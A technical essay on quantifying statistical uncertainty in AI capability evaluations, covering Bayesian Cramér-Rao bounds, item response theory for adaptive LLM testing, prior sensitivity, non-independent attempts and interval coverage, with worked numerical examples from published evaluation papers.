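Ghosh (2024), in *Cramer-Rao Posterior Bounds in the Spirit of van Trees*, extends the method to several unknowns, such as separate abilities for coding and for cyber tasks. The posterior covariance matrix is at least the inverse of the covariance matrix of the log-posterior's slopes. Unlike the van Trees inequality, this bound does not average over data sets. The paper also contrasts the two by the slopes they use, which for van Trees are those of the log joint density. For a given data set these are identical to the log-posterior's slopes, since the joint density is the posterior times a factor that does not involve the unknowns.

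Once the posterior is available, these bounds add no information about the error, but they suggest a check on computer-generated samples from it. If the posterior density falls to zero at the ends of its range, the product of θ − m and the slope of the log-posterior should average to −1 over the samples. But a sampler stuck on one of two well-separated peaks would also pass this check, because the other peak has almost no effect on the slope there.

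### Bounds for the next measurement

Engineers who track moving targets have a more practical reason to condition on past data. Zuo (2011), in *Conditional Posterior Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Distributed Target Tracking in Sensor Networks*, calls the usual bound "off-line" because it averages over all measurements, including those already made. If the target moves unpredictably, a bound based on what was known at the start soon becomes irrelevant. Zuo's conditional bound fixes past measurements at their observed values and averages only over the target's possible positions and the next measurement. Energy and bandwidth limit how many sensors can be active at once, so the tracker uses the bound to decide which to switch on.

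Zheng, Ozdemir and colleagues (2012), in *New Conditional Posterior Cramér-Rao Lower Bounds for Nonlinear Sequential Bayesian Estimation*, proposed two alternatives to Zuo's bound that were very close to it on a standard test problem. Both use the random samples with which the tracking program already represents the posterior. Those samples also give the current posterior variance, so the bounds are useful only for future time steps. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the measured values do not affect the posterior variance, so one of the new bounds is identical to the off-line bound.

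An evaluator could use a conditional bound to decide whether more attempts are worthwhile, but for a success rate, the exact expected variance is just as easy to compute. With a Beta(3, 3) prior and three successes in ten attempts, the posterior variance is 0.0138 and the posterior's Beta parameters sum to 16. Each further attempt adds 1 to that sum, so the expected variance after ten more attempts is 0.0138 × 16/26, or 0.0085. The conditional bound is 0.0080. If the first ten attempts had all failed, the expected variance after ten more would be 0.0055, but the conditional bound would be only 0.0032.

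The conditional bound still applies only to an average over the results yet to come. If three successes in ten were followed by ten straight failures, the posterior variance would be 0.0066, below the conditional bound of 0.0080.

### The case for a figure fixed in advance

There is a reasonable argument for quoting an error figure that does not depend on the result, because bad luck can make both the estimate and its stated error too small. Suppose a system's true success rate is 0.2 and it fails all ten attempts. Under a uniform prior, the evaluator reports 0.083 with a standard deviation of 0.077, so the estimate is too low by 0.117. The square root of the MMSE is 0.118 for every result, and by that measure an error of this size is ordinary. A fixed figure also removes the temptation to prefer the test that happened to produce the narrowest posterior.

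The small standard deviation is still correct if the prior is right. With a uniform prior, one system in eleven would fail all ten attempts, and the average squared error among those systems would equal the posterior variance of 0.0059. A system with a true rate of 0.2 has a larger error than is typical for that group. An evaluator who thinks such systems are more common than the uniform prior implies has a reason to change the prior, but the MMSE and the bound also depend on it. The fixed figure of 0.118 can also be too small, since the posterior standard deviation after five successes is 0.139.

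The argument is stronger for comparing test designs before any results exist. Statisticians who plan studies do average over possible results, and *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Binomial Proportions* (M'Lan, Joseph and Wolfson, 2008) compares several ways of doing so. With a Jeffreys prior, 151 attempts are enough for 95% intervals to have an average width of 0.1. Fixing the width at 0.1 and requiring the intervals to contain 95% posterior probability on average takes 226 attempts. The strictest criterion in the paper requires every possible result to meet the target, which takes about 380. All of these calculations use the posteriors themselves, and none needs a Cramér-Rao bound.

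Like the bound, the MMSE is fixed before the test and can be used to compare designs. It is also the quantity the evaluator wants to minimise, whereas the bound can rank designs in the wrong order. The long test in the earlier example carried 500 units of information about half of the systems and 5 about the rest. Another test might carry 100 units about every system. Leaving out the prior, the bound is 0.004 for the uneven test and 0.010 for the even one, while the average errors are about 0.101 and 0.010. The bound therefore ranks the uneven test first, although the even test's average error is about ten times smaller. With a uniform prior on a success rate, the ordinary formula can't rank designs at all, because it gives zero for both five attempts and five hundred.

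A high bound can still rule out a design. With the Beta(3, 3) prior, an evaluator who needs a typical error of 0.08 can reject a ten-attempt test because the bound shows that the typical error is at least 0.105. If the target were 0.11, the bound would not rule out the test, but the MMSE would, because it corresponds to a typical error of 0.116.

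## Standard errors from Fisher information in adaptive AI testing

The calculations so far treat every attempt as equally hard. Most AI benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and a system that passes ten hard ones is probably more capable than one that passes ten easy ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, assigns each item a difficulty and a discrimination, and is used to estimate a system's ability from which items it passes. An adaptive test also uses the theory to choose the next item and often to decide when to stop. Both decisions are usually based on Fisher information.

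### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter model, a system with ability θ passes an item with probability

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of passing is one half. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability, so an item with a high a separates systems just above b from systems just below it. METR's time-horizon curve is similar but uses the time a human expert needs instead of an estimated difficulty.

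The slope of P is aP(1 − P), and the Fisher information in a single pass or fail is the squared slope divided by P(1 − P). The item information is therefore

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's Fisher information peaks at a²/4, when its difficulty equals the system's ability, and falls towards zero when the system is almost sure to pass or fail. If the results are independent for a given ability, the information from different items adds up. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that most item banks concentrate their information at medium abilities, so very weak and very strong systems get the least precise estimates. This is a problem for evaluators of frontier systems, who care mainly about the top of the scale.

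*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses Fisher information to measure how well each of its proof tasks separates language models within a chosen range of ability.

### The bound and the plug-in standard error

Psychometricians often give ability a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound is then

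1 / (E[Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)] + 1)

The sum runs over the items in the test, and the average is over the prior. The 1 is the prior information.

Evaluators more often report the plug-in standard error, which is

1 / √(Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ))

with each Pᵢ computed at the estimated ability. This formula has no prior term, and it takes the information at one point instead of averaging it, so the figure changes with the results. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020), which deals with a test of work disability, calls it the Cramér-Rao lower bound and describes it as a large-sample approximation for unbiased estimators. But an ability estimate that uses a prior is biased, and ten items are not a large sample.

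Suppose that a test has ten identical items with a = 1 and b = 0, and that a system passes all of them. The slope of the log-posterior is 10(1 − P) − θ, which is zero at θ = 1.63. This is the posterior mode, and P there is 0.837. Then

information = 10 × 0.837 × 0.163 = 1.37

plug-in standard error = 1/√1.37 = 0.86

approximate posterior standard deviation = 1/√(1.37 + 1) = 0.65

Numerical integration gives an exact posterior standard deviation of 0.66, so the plug-in figure is about 30% too high. Without a prior, the ability estimate would be the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is infinite because the likelihood of ten passes keeps rising with ability, and its plug-in error would be infinite too.

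| Figure | All ten passed | Five of ten passed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Square root of the MMSE | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Plug-in standard error | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Approximate posterior standard deviation | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Exact posterior standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The bound is nearly tight here. P(1 − P) averages 0.207 over the prior, so the bound is 1/(2.07 + 1), or 0.326. The MMSE is 0.332, which gives a tightness ratio of 0.98. With a = 1 and b = 0, ability is the log-odds of success. Under a uniform prior on the success rate, the ratio for the log-odds after ten attempts was only 0.69. The ratio is higher here because the standard normal prior gives much less weight to extreme log-odds.

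The plug-in error can also be too low, even when the statistical model is exactly right. Suppose a system passes one of two items with a = 4 and b = 0 and fails the other. The ability estimate is 0, the information at that estimate is 2 × 16/4 = 8, and the plug-in error is 0.35. The exact posterior standard deviation is 0.40. The plug-in error is lower because steep items provide a lot of information only over a narrow range of abilities, and the posterior extends beyond that range to abilities where these two items provide little. Adding the prior term lowers the plug-in error to 0.33, slightly further from the exact value.

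### How ATLAS decides when to stop

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, present ATLAS, an adaptive test for language models that appeared at the ICML 2026 conference. They took the results of several thousand language models on five public benchmarks and fitted a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of passing for even the weakest systems. A new language model then takes the test as follows:

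1. ATLAS sets the ability estimate to 0 and asks the question whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. After the answer, it updates the estimate to the posterior mean.
3. It computes the plug-in standard error at that estimate from all the questions asked so far.
4. It stops if the language model has answered at least 30 questions and the standard error is no higher than a target. It also stops after 500 questions.
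5. Otherwise, it finds the five unused questions with the most information at the current estimate, asks one of them at random, and returns to step 2.

The standard error omits the prior used in the estimate, but this makes little difference at a target standard error of 0.1. The information must reach 100 to meet that target, and adding 1 for a standard normal prior would lower the standard error only from 0.1 to 0.0995. A stopping rule based on the posterior standard deviation would therefore end the test at almost the same point.

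Li and colleagues then compared each estimate with one based on the whole bank of questions that had passed their filters. If the gaps between the two estimates were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size would be 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.08.

| Benchmark | Average questions asked | Mean absolute gap | Root mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.25 |
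| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.31 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.27 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.08 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. For HellaSwag, the mean gap is 0.157, with a standard error of 0.010 across 386 language models. The individual gaps therefore have a standard deviation of 0.010 × √386 = 0.196, and the root mean squared gap is √(0.157² + 0.196²), or 0.25.

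Only TruthfulQA meets the target on both measures. On WinoGrande, the mean gap is about twice its target but the root mean squared gap is three times its target, so a minority of language models must have very large gaps. Someone comparing two models cannot tell from a uniform standard error of 0.1 whether either belongs to that minority.

### Why the gaps exceed the target

Part of the excess comes from using two different estimators. Li and colleagues scored the adaptive test with the posterior mean and the whole bank with a weighted-likelihood method, which corrects for bias without using a prior. When they used the posterior mean for both, the mean gap on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087, close to the expected 0.08. On WinoGrande it fell only to 0.136, and on TruthfulQA it rose slightly, to 0.072.

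The fall on HellaSwag is surprisingly large. With a plug-in error of 0.1, a standard normal prior would move an estimate of 2 by only about 0.02, and an estimate based on 5,600 questions by even less. The two methods differ most at extreme abilities, where the questions carry little information, so a few very weak or very strong language models may account for most of the change.

Random error in the whole-bank estimate is a less promising explanation. The whole bank includes the questions that ATLAS asked, so the two estimates share some of their error. If the statistical model were right and both estimates were efficient, the variance of the gap would be about

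1/I(test) − 1/I(bank)

With standard errors of 0.10 for the test and 0.05 for the bank, the gap would have a standard deviation of 0.087 and an average size of 0.07. Sampling error in the reference therefore reduces the expected gap and makes the observed excess slightly harder to explain.

A small gap does not prove that the ability estimate is accurate. In a separate experiment on college chemistry, ATLAS gave every language model all 77 questions in the bank without reaching the 0.1 target, so the plug-in error was presumably still above 0.1. The mean gap was only 0.029. Both estimates came from the same answers, so the gap could only come from the difference in method.

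Errors in the estimated discriminations probably matter more. To collect information of 100 from 41 questions, ATLAS needs about 2.4 per question. Under a two-parameter model, a question with discrimination a provides at most a²/4, so providing 2.4 requires an a of at least 3.1, or higher if the question has a minimum chance of passing. With a = 1, the test would need at least 400 questions. If the true discriminations were 20% lower than the estimates, the information would be 36% lower, and a nominal standard error of 0.1 would actually be 0.125. ATLAS also favors the questions that seem most informative, whose discriminations are more likely to be overestimated by chance.

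The choice of statistical model alone can greatly change the apparent precision. On WinoGrande, the three-parameter version reached a plug-in error of 0.1 after an average of 70 questions, and the two-parameter version after 198. A minimum chance of passing lowers an item's information when a and b stay the same, so the extra information in the three-parameter fit must have come from elsewhere, presumably from higher discriminations. The longer test had a smaller mean gap, 0.121 instead of 0.155, but this was still above the target of 0.1.

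Overall measures of fit do little to predict the problem. By the usual standard, HellaSwag and GSM8K fit well and TruthfulQA fit worst of the five benchmarks, yet TruthfulQA had the smallest gaps. Li and colleagues also looked for pairs of questions whose answers were more strongly related than the model allowed. Such pairs were rare, though slightly more common on TruthfulQA. Both checks cover the whole question bank, but ATLAS uses a small and unusual selection from it, which could fit much worse than average.

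The most worrying result for frontier systems is that the mean gap at the 0.1 target rose from 0.084 to 0.126 when Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on language models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. Holding out one family of language models instead raised the gap only to 0.091. The plug-in standard error takes the calibration as given, so it is as small for a system unlike its predecessors as for a familiar one.

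### Forty attempts at every item

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, May 2026) introduced Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for prompts that a language model passes about half the time, because these carry the most information about its ability. Wang and colleagues calibrated items on nine language models, running each language model forty times on each item. The items fell into four categories, such as refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to agree with a false claim. For the calibration, they used the Rasch model, which is the two-parameter model with every a equal to 1.

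The paper labels 1/√I the "posterior SE", even though the formula has no prior term. Wang and colleagues stop testing when the estimate has changed by less than 0.02 three times in a row. They don't use the posterior error as a stopping rule because a tight prior can make it small before the data have settled the estimate. That is a fair objection to a real posterior standard deviation, but it doesn't apply to 1/√I, which a prior can affect only by moving the estimate.

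The printed formula for I also adds P(1 − P) only once per item, leaving out the forty trials. Under that formula, the 293 harmful-request items would give an I of at most 73 and a standard error of at least 0.117. The reported average standard error is 0.029, so the actual calculation must have counted every trial.

Counting every trial is correct only if the Rasch model holds exactly. If one item is unusually easy for a language model given its ability, forty attempts measure the success rate on that item very well, but repeating the item does not average out its peculiarity. For the prompts that the method found, the predicted and observed pass rates typically differed by about 0.2, whereas chance variation over forty trials would produce a difference of only about 0.08. Removing the random part leaves √(0.2² − 0.079²), or 0.18. Near a pass rate of one half, this corresponds to about 0.73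 on the ability scale, since P changes there by 0.25 per unit.

An ability estimate based on forty attempts at one such item has a sampling variance of 1/(40 × 0.25) = 0.10. The item's peculiarity adds about 0.73² = 0.54, for a total of 0.64. If peculiarities are independent across items, the true standard error is about 2.5 times the plug-in standard error, and further attempts at the same items would reduce only the sampling variance. One attempt at each of forty different items would give a variance of about (4 + 0.54)/40 = 0.11. An evaluator limited to forty attempts would therefore get a much more precise estimate by spreading them over forty items, if there are that many.

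The results on five new language models are consistent with this. Estimates from all the calibrated items had average standard errors between 0.021 and 0.031 across categories. For language models within the range of the original nine, the shorter adaptive tests differed from those estimates by 0.13 to 0.24 on average. An adaptive test has a larger standard error than the full set, so some of the gap is sampling noise. But noise alone would produce average gaps of this size only if the information from the adaptive tests were about 11 to 38. One well-matched item supplies 10 under the Rasch model, and every adaptive test used five items spread over the difficulty range, followed by at least three more selected for their information. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in most categories, though the averages are rough with only five language models.

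Outside the calibrated range, two ability estimates for the same model are hard to reconcile with their standard errors. To place Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the scale for resisting pressure, Wang and colleagues generated fifty new items near its apparent level. They estimated its ability as 2.96 (standard error 0.022) using the new items and all the original ones, and as 2.35 (standard error 0.040) using the new items and only the adaptively chosen original ones. The estimates differ by 0.61 even though both use all fifty new items.

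### Choosing items by their information

Fisher information can be useful for choosing questions even where it gives a poor standard error. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fits the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models. Its method estimates ability by the posterior mode, asks the question with the most information at that estimate, and repeats this for a fixed number of questions. Because the test length is fixed, an error in the information makes the choice of questions less efficient but doesn't end the test too early.

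Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six language models at many points in their training. Among other things, they measured how well a model's score on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an existing method that also used ten questions. Scores also fluctuated less than half as much from one stage of training to the next. These gains on very short tests show that the questions were well chosen, but they don't measure how far any single ability estimate was from the truth.

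Choosing items by their information at a single ability estimate can work poorly early in a test, when that estimate may be far off. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) lists two older remedies. One is to average each item's information over the current posterior for ability. The other is to compute the posterior variance that each possible next item would leave.

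The averaging can change an item's apparent value several times over. An item with a = 2 and b = 3 has information of only 0.010 at an ability of 0. If the evaluator's uncertainty about ability is a standard normal distribution, the average information is 0.049, because the system may be strong enough for the item to be useful. The higher average doesn't guarantee precision, because most of it comes from abilities above 1, which have a probability of only 16%.

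*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, July 2026) compared the information computed from point estimates with the information averaged over uncertainty about the questions' difficulty, rather than the models' ability. The data covered 12 language models and 29,309 questions. At the strongest model's ability, 88% of the questions provided almost no information according to the point estimates, but only 6.5% did after averaging.

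Mandujano Reyes then used each criterion to choose sets of 50 to 1,000 questions and checked how well each set reproduced the ranking from all the questions. Averaged information did better in eight of ten comparisons, and point estimates did better in the two with 50 questions. Neither reliably beat random selection. With 200 questions, the rank correlation based on accuracy was 0.53 for point estimates, 0.77 for averaged information and about 0.87 for random questions. The reference ranking came from the same fitted model and the same questions, which makes the task easy for a random sample, as Mandujano Reyes acknowledges, but the result is still poor for criteria meant to find the best questions.

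The same paper computed a posterior for each language model's ability and found that only 2 of 66 pairs differed with a probability above 95%. These intervals are probably much too wide, so the result does not ease the concern that standard errors are too small. With about 20,000 answers from each language model, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, small enough to separate most language models on a leaderboard. Mandujano Reyes compared predicted and observed pass rates on held-out answers, and for ability they agreed fairly well. But this only checks the probability of a correct answer, and the pass rates can agree even if the intervals for ability are several times too wide.

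## When the posterior error is itself wrong

The average posterior variance equals the MMSE when true success rates follow the evaluator's prior and results arise as the likelihood describes. If either assumption fails, the posterior standard deviation can be far from the real error.

The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound can't reveal such a failure. It depends on the same prior and likelihood as the posterior but not on the test results, so its value is the same whether the system passes every attempt or none. An overconfident prior also contains more prior information, which lowers both the bound and the posterior standard deviation, so the two can look consistent when both are badly wrong.

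### A prior that is too narrow

Suppose an evaluator expects success to be rare and uses a Beta(3, 30) prior, and the system then succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts. The posterior is Beta(8, 35), with a mean of 8/43 = 0.186 and a standard deviation of 0.059. If the true rate is 0.5, as the raw result suggests, it is more than five posterior standard deviations above the posterior mean. The prior has the weight of 33 attempts, so ten real ones can't move the estimate far. Even after ten successes in ten attempts, the upper end of the 95% interval would be about 0.45.

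How much harm the mistake does depends on its direction. The table compares the root mean squared error of the posterior mean after ten attempts with the error the evaluator would state, which is the square root of the average posterior variance.

| Prior used | Actual distribution of success rates | Stated error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 30) | Beta(3, 30) | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Beta(3, 30) | uniform | 0.058 | 0.385 |
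| uniform | uniform | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| uniform | Beta(3, 30) | 0.099 | 0.101 |

An evaluator who uses a uniform prior when success is rare loses more than half the achievable precision but still states the error almost correctly. An evaluator who uses the narrow prior when rates are uniformly distributed understates the error by a factor of nearly seven. The bound is even more misleading in that case, because it corresponds to an error of 0.029.

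The data can expose a bad prior, because the prior implies a probability for every possible number of successes. Under Beta(3, 30), the chance of five or more successes in ten attempts is 0.5%. An evaluator who sees five should doubt the prior before relying on the posterior. As a related check before the test, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends simulating results from the prior to see whether they look sensible.

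Another safeguard is to build some doubt into the prior, for example by making it Beta(3, 30) with probability 0.9 and uniform with probability 0.1. After one success in ten, the posterior is 0.095 ± 0.048 (mean and standard deviation), almost the same as the 0.093 ± 0.044 from Beta(3, 30) alone. After five successes in ten, it is 0.41 ± 0.19, so a surprising result now widens the posterior, as it should.

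Priors matter for less surprising results too. Three successes in ten attempts give the following posteriors:

| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that the rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.318 | 0.134 | 0.79 |
| Beta(3, 3) | 0.375 | 0.117 | 0.94 |
| Beta(3, 30) | 0.140 | 0.052 | 0.13 |

The Jeffreys and Beta(3, 3) estimates differ by less than half a standard deviation, and the uniform prior's 0.333 lies between them. Beta(3, 30) leads to a different conclusion about whether the system passes a 20% threshold. It also has the smallest standard deviation of the three, so someone comparing only the stated errors would prefer it.

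Statisticians who work on AI evaluation disagree about how informative the prior should be. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the benchmark results determine the error bars, and they point out that an informative prior gives the narrowest valid intervals only if it is correct. Luettgau and colleagues argue, in effect, that a uniform prior is also an assumption, and often an unreasonable one, since an evaluator usually knows roughly how hard a task is and how similar models performed. They prefer mildly informative priors, stated openly so that others can criticize them. With ten attempts, the table above is a reason for caution. A narrow prior helps if it is correct, but it can also produce a confident wrong answer, and the evaluator often can't tell which has happened.

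### A normal prior and very strong systems

The standard normal prior common in adaptive testing works well for test-takers near the middle of the scale. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a much wider range, with 100 test-takers at each of 36 abilities evenly spaced from −3.5 to 3.5. The simulated test used the estimated difficulties and discriminations of 2,815 medical exam questions, and it estimated ability by the posterior mean under this prior. When the test stopped at a standard error of 0.5 or less, the root mean squared error was 0.72. Asking every question reduced the error to 0.10.

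If the test computed its standard error with the plug-in formula, which leaves out the prior, the formula could account for part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.72. The paper's appendices give formulas for the posterior mean and for choosing questions, but none for the standard error. A rough calculation can still show whether the formula contributes to the gap.

If 0.5 is the posterior standard deviation, the posterior variance is 1/4 and the total information is 4, of which the prior supplies 1 and the answers 3. With approximately normal posteriors, the estimate is then three-quarters of the true ability on average, with a random variance of 3/16. The mean squared error at ability θ is

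θ²/16 + 3/16

The mean of θ² over the 36 simulated abilities is 4.32, which gives a root mean squared error of 0.68 if 0.5 is the posterior standard deviation. If 0.5 is the plug-in error, the answers alone provide 4 units of information, and the same calculation gives 0.58. The observed 0.72 is closer to the first figure. Zheng and colleagues also convert the standard error to a reliability with the formula 1 − SE², which is the natural formula for a posterior standard deviation when the prior variance is 1.

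The prior is therefore the more likely cause. If the abilities had followed the standard normal prior, θ² would have averaged 1 and the formula would have given exactly 0.5. In the simulation, 44% of test-takers had abilities beyond ±2, compared with 5% under the prior. At an ability of 3.5, the approximation gives an average underestimate of 0.9, although the stated error is still 0.5. Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose the even spread of abilities as a demanding test, so this result is expected. But a frontier system is often stronger than everything evaluators have measured before, and this prior causes the largest errors at such extremes. A stricter target helps because it requires more answers, which reduce the prior's influence. For a target of 0.224, the same approximation gives an overall error of 0.24.

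The prior had another weakness when Zheng and colleagues tested 38 real language models. Zero on their scale is the average ability of the medical students whose answers calibrated the questions, and 34 of the 38 models scored above it on the full set. The adaptive test still ranked all 38 in the same order as the full set did. Several neighbouring models differed by 0.01 or less, so errors as large as the test's target standard error of 0.3 would almost certainly have swapped some pairs. The perfect ranking therefore needs an explanation before anyone counts it as evidence of accuracy.

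### Attempts that are not independent

The binomial likelihood assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable when the evaluator repeats one task and only wants to know the success rate on that task. It fails when the evaluator repeats a few tasks to estimate the success rate on a wider category, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Let T be the number of tasks, m the attempts at each, and p the average success rate in the category. Write ρ for the correlation between two attempts at the same task, which is also the share of the pass/fail variance that comes from differences between tasks. The variance of the overall observed rate is

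p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (Tm)

Without the factor in square brackets, this is the usual binomial variance for Tm attempts. With five tasks, ten attempts at each and ρ = 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the 50 attempts give as much information as 50/5.5, or about 9, independent attempts. One attempt at each task would be equivalent to 5 independent attempts, and unlimited attempts at the same five tasks would be equivalent to only 10.

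If 15 of the 50 attempts succeed, an evaluator who assumes independence and a uniform prior reports 0.31 ± 0.06. Dividing the successes and failures by 5.5 gives roughly 0.34 ± 0.14, which is about as precise as an estimate from three successes in ten attempts at ten different tasks.

The correct error also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For the average success rate on just these five tasks, differences between tasks don't add to the error, and the standard error is about 0.05, slightly lower than if all 50 attempts were treated as interchangeable. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues treat benchmark accuracy as a distinct quantity for this reason. An evaluator who doesn't say which quantity they are estimating could honestly report an error of either 0.05 or 0.14.

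Hierarchical models account for the dependence by giving each task its own success rate and treating those rates as draws from a shared distribution. HiBayES, a software package from AISI, fits such models to evaluation results. Luettgau and colleagues applied it to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1, which a single binomial distribution can't reproduce, so the researchers modeled each task's rate as a draw from a Beta distribution. In data like these, ρ is close to 1, so ten attempts at a task provide little more information than one.

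The model estimates the shared distribution and the individual rates together. If the shared distribution were Beta(0.3, 0.7), which has a mean of 0.3 and gives ρ = 0.5, a task with no successes in ten attempts would have an estimated rate of 0.3/11, or about 0.03. A task with a single failed attempt would have an estimated rate of 0.3/2, or 0.15, because one failure is weak evidence and the estimate still depends heavily on the other tasks. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

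Pooling can also change the overall score. When Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored about 0.47 on 1,257 coding questions and 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all the answers is about 0.78, closer to the reasoning score mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subjects' scores, with an interval that included both.

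But a hierarchical model needs a prior for how much tasks or subjects differ, and data from only a few of them provide little information about that spread. In this example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between subjects, measured in log-odds, a prior with a scale of 0.1. The observed rates of 0.47 and 0.84 are 1.8 apart in log-odds, but thousands of answers easily overrode the prior. With ten answers per subject, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates close together and given both a misleadingly small error. The evaluator has to choose the prior for the spread as carefully as the prior for the success rate.

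Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unsafe in small tests. It treats two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Under a uniform prior, 5 successes in 10 give an interval from 0.23 to 0.77, which contains the interval for 500 successes in 1,000. The rule would therefore call these models equivalent, even though the first model's rate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. Its interval is wide because there is little data, which is not evidence that the models perform equally well.

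Resampling is an alternative that needs no prior. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the scenarios within each application, then the configurations within each scenario, then the runs. Resampling only the runs leaves out the variation in scenario difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives formulas for propagating uncertainty from repeated samples to instances and scenarios. It also warns that simple averaging is not enough when there are few instances.

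*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a bootstrap over clusters of related results with hierarchical Bayesian models. As the amount of data changed, the bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially, while the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian estimates are accurate, because a strong prior makes estimates stable even when they are wrong.

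### What coverage experiments can test

Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests to measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true success rate. For each of 100 true success rates, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, which gave 80,000 tests. They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated the whole exercise five times with different random seeds.

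Besides Bayesian and normal-approximation intervals, they tried the Clopper-Pearson interval, usually called "exact" because it guarantees at least the stated coverage at every success rate. For a count of successes, average coverage under uniform success rates can also be worked out directly. For nominal 95% intervals and ten attempts:

| Interval | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% |
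| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 98% |

The normal approximation's intervals contain the true success rate less often than they should, in large part because they have zero width when all trials fail or all succeed. The exact interval is wider than necessary for most success rates.

A Bayesian 95% interval has 95% coverage by construction, because the analysis assumes the prior is right, and that coverage is only an average over success rates. After ten failures in ten attempts, the central 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.28. A system with a true success rate of 0.001 almost always fails all ten attempts, so the interval almost never contains its true rate. The miss is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that coverage can average 95% and still be close to zero at particular rates.

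When Bowyer and colleagues drew success rates from narrower distributions but kept the uniform prior in the analysis, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, though the excess width shrank quickly with more data. These experiments cover only the safer mistake, a prior that is too vague. A prior that is too narrow can exclude the true rate entirely. With a Beta(3, 30) prior and a true rate of 0.5, a 95% interval after ten attempts has zero coverage, because no possible number of successes produces an interval that reaches 0.5.

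Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, with success rates that differed between groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Standard errors adjusted for clustering still gave too little coverage in small tests. The model again had an advantage, because the simulation drew the spread between groups from the distribution the model assumed. That distribution implies an average within-group correlation of about 0.6. An evaluator whose tasks vary in some other way can't count on equally good coverage.

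Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a harder test by drawing small samples from the results of large real benchmarks and from artificial distributions. For tests of 15 to 100 items, bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident. When two models answered the same pass/fail questions, the Bonett-Price interval, an older formula, had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. For a single success rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude most of the ten-attempt tests in this field. That seems too strict for a single success rate, where a wide interval is still informative, but it is a sensible warning about more complicated comparisons.

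### Errors outside the statistical model

A posterior describes the success rate of the system as the evaluator ran and graded it, on tasks like those in the test. Readers usually want something broader, such as what the model could do with a skilled user.

Weak elicitation is one reason for the difference. A model may perform below its ability because of poor prompts, too small a budget or an unsuitable scaffold (the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions). More attempts under the same conditions then make the evaluator more confident in a success rate that understates the model's capability. Suppose the rate is 0.3 with the evaluator's scaffold and 0.5 with a better one. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate is at least 0.5 is 11% after 3 successes in 10 attempts and below 0.01% after 30 in 100.

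In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much scaffolds matter across 22 benchmarks and 30,859 runs. They estimated reliability, the share of the variance relevant to a ranking that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

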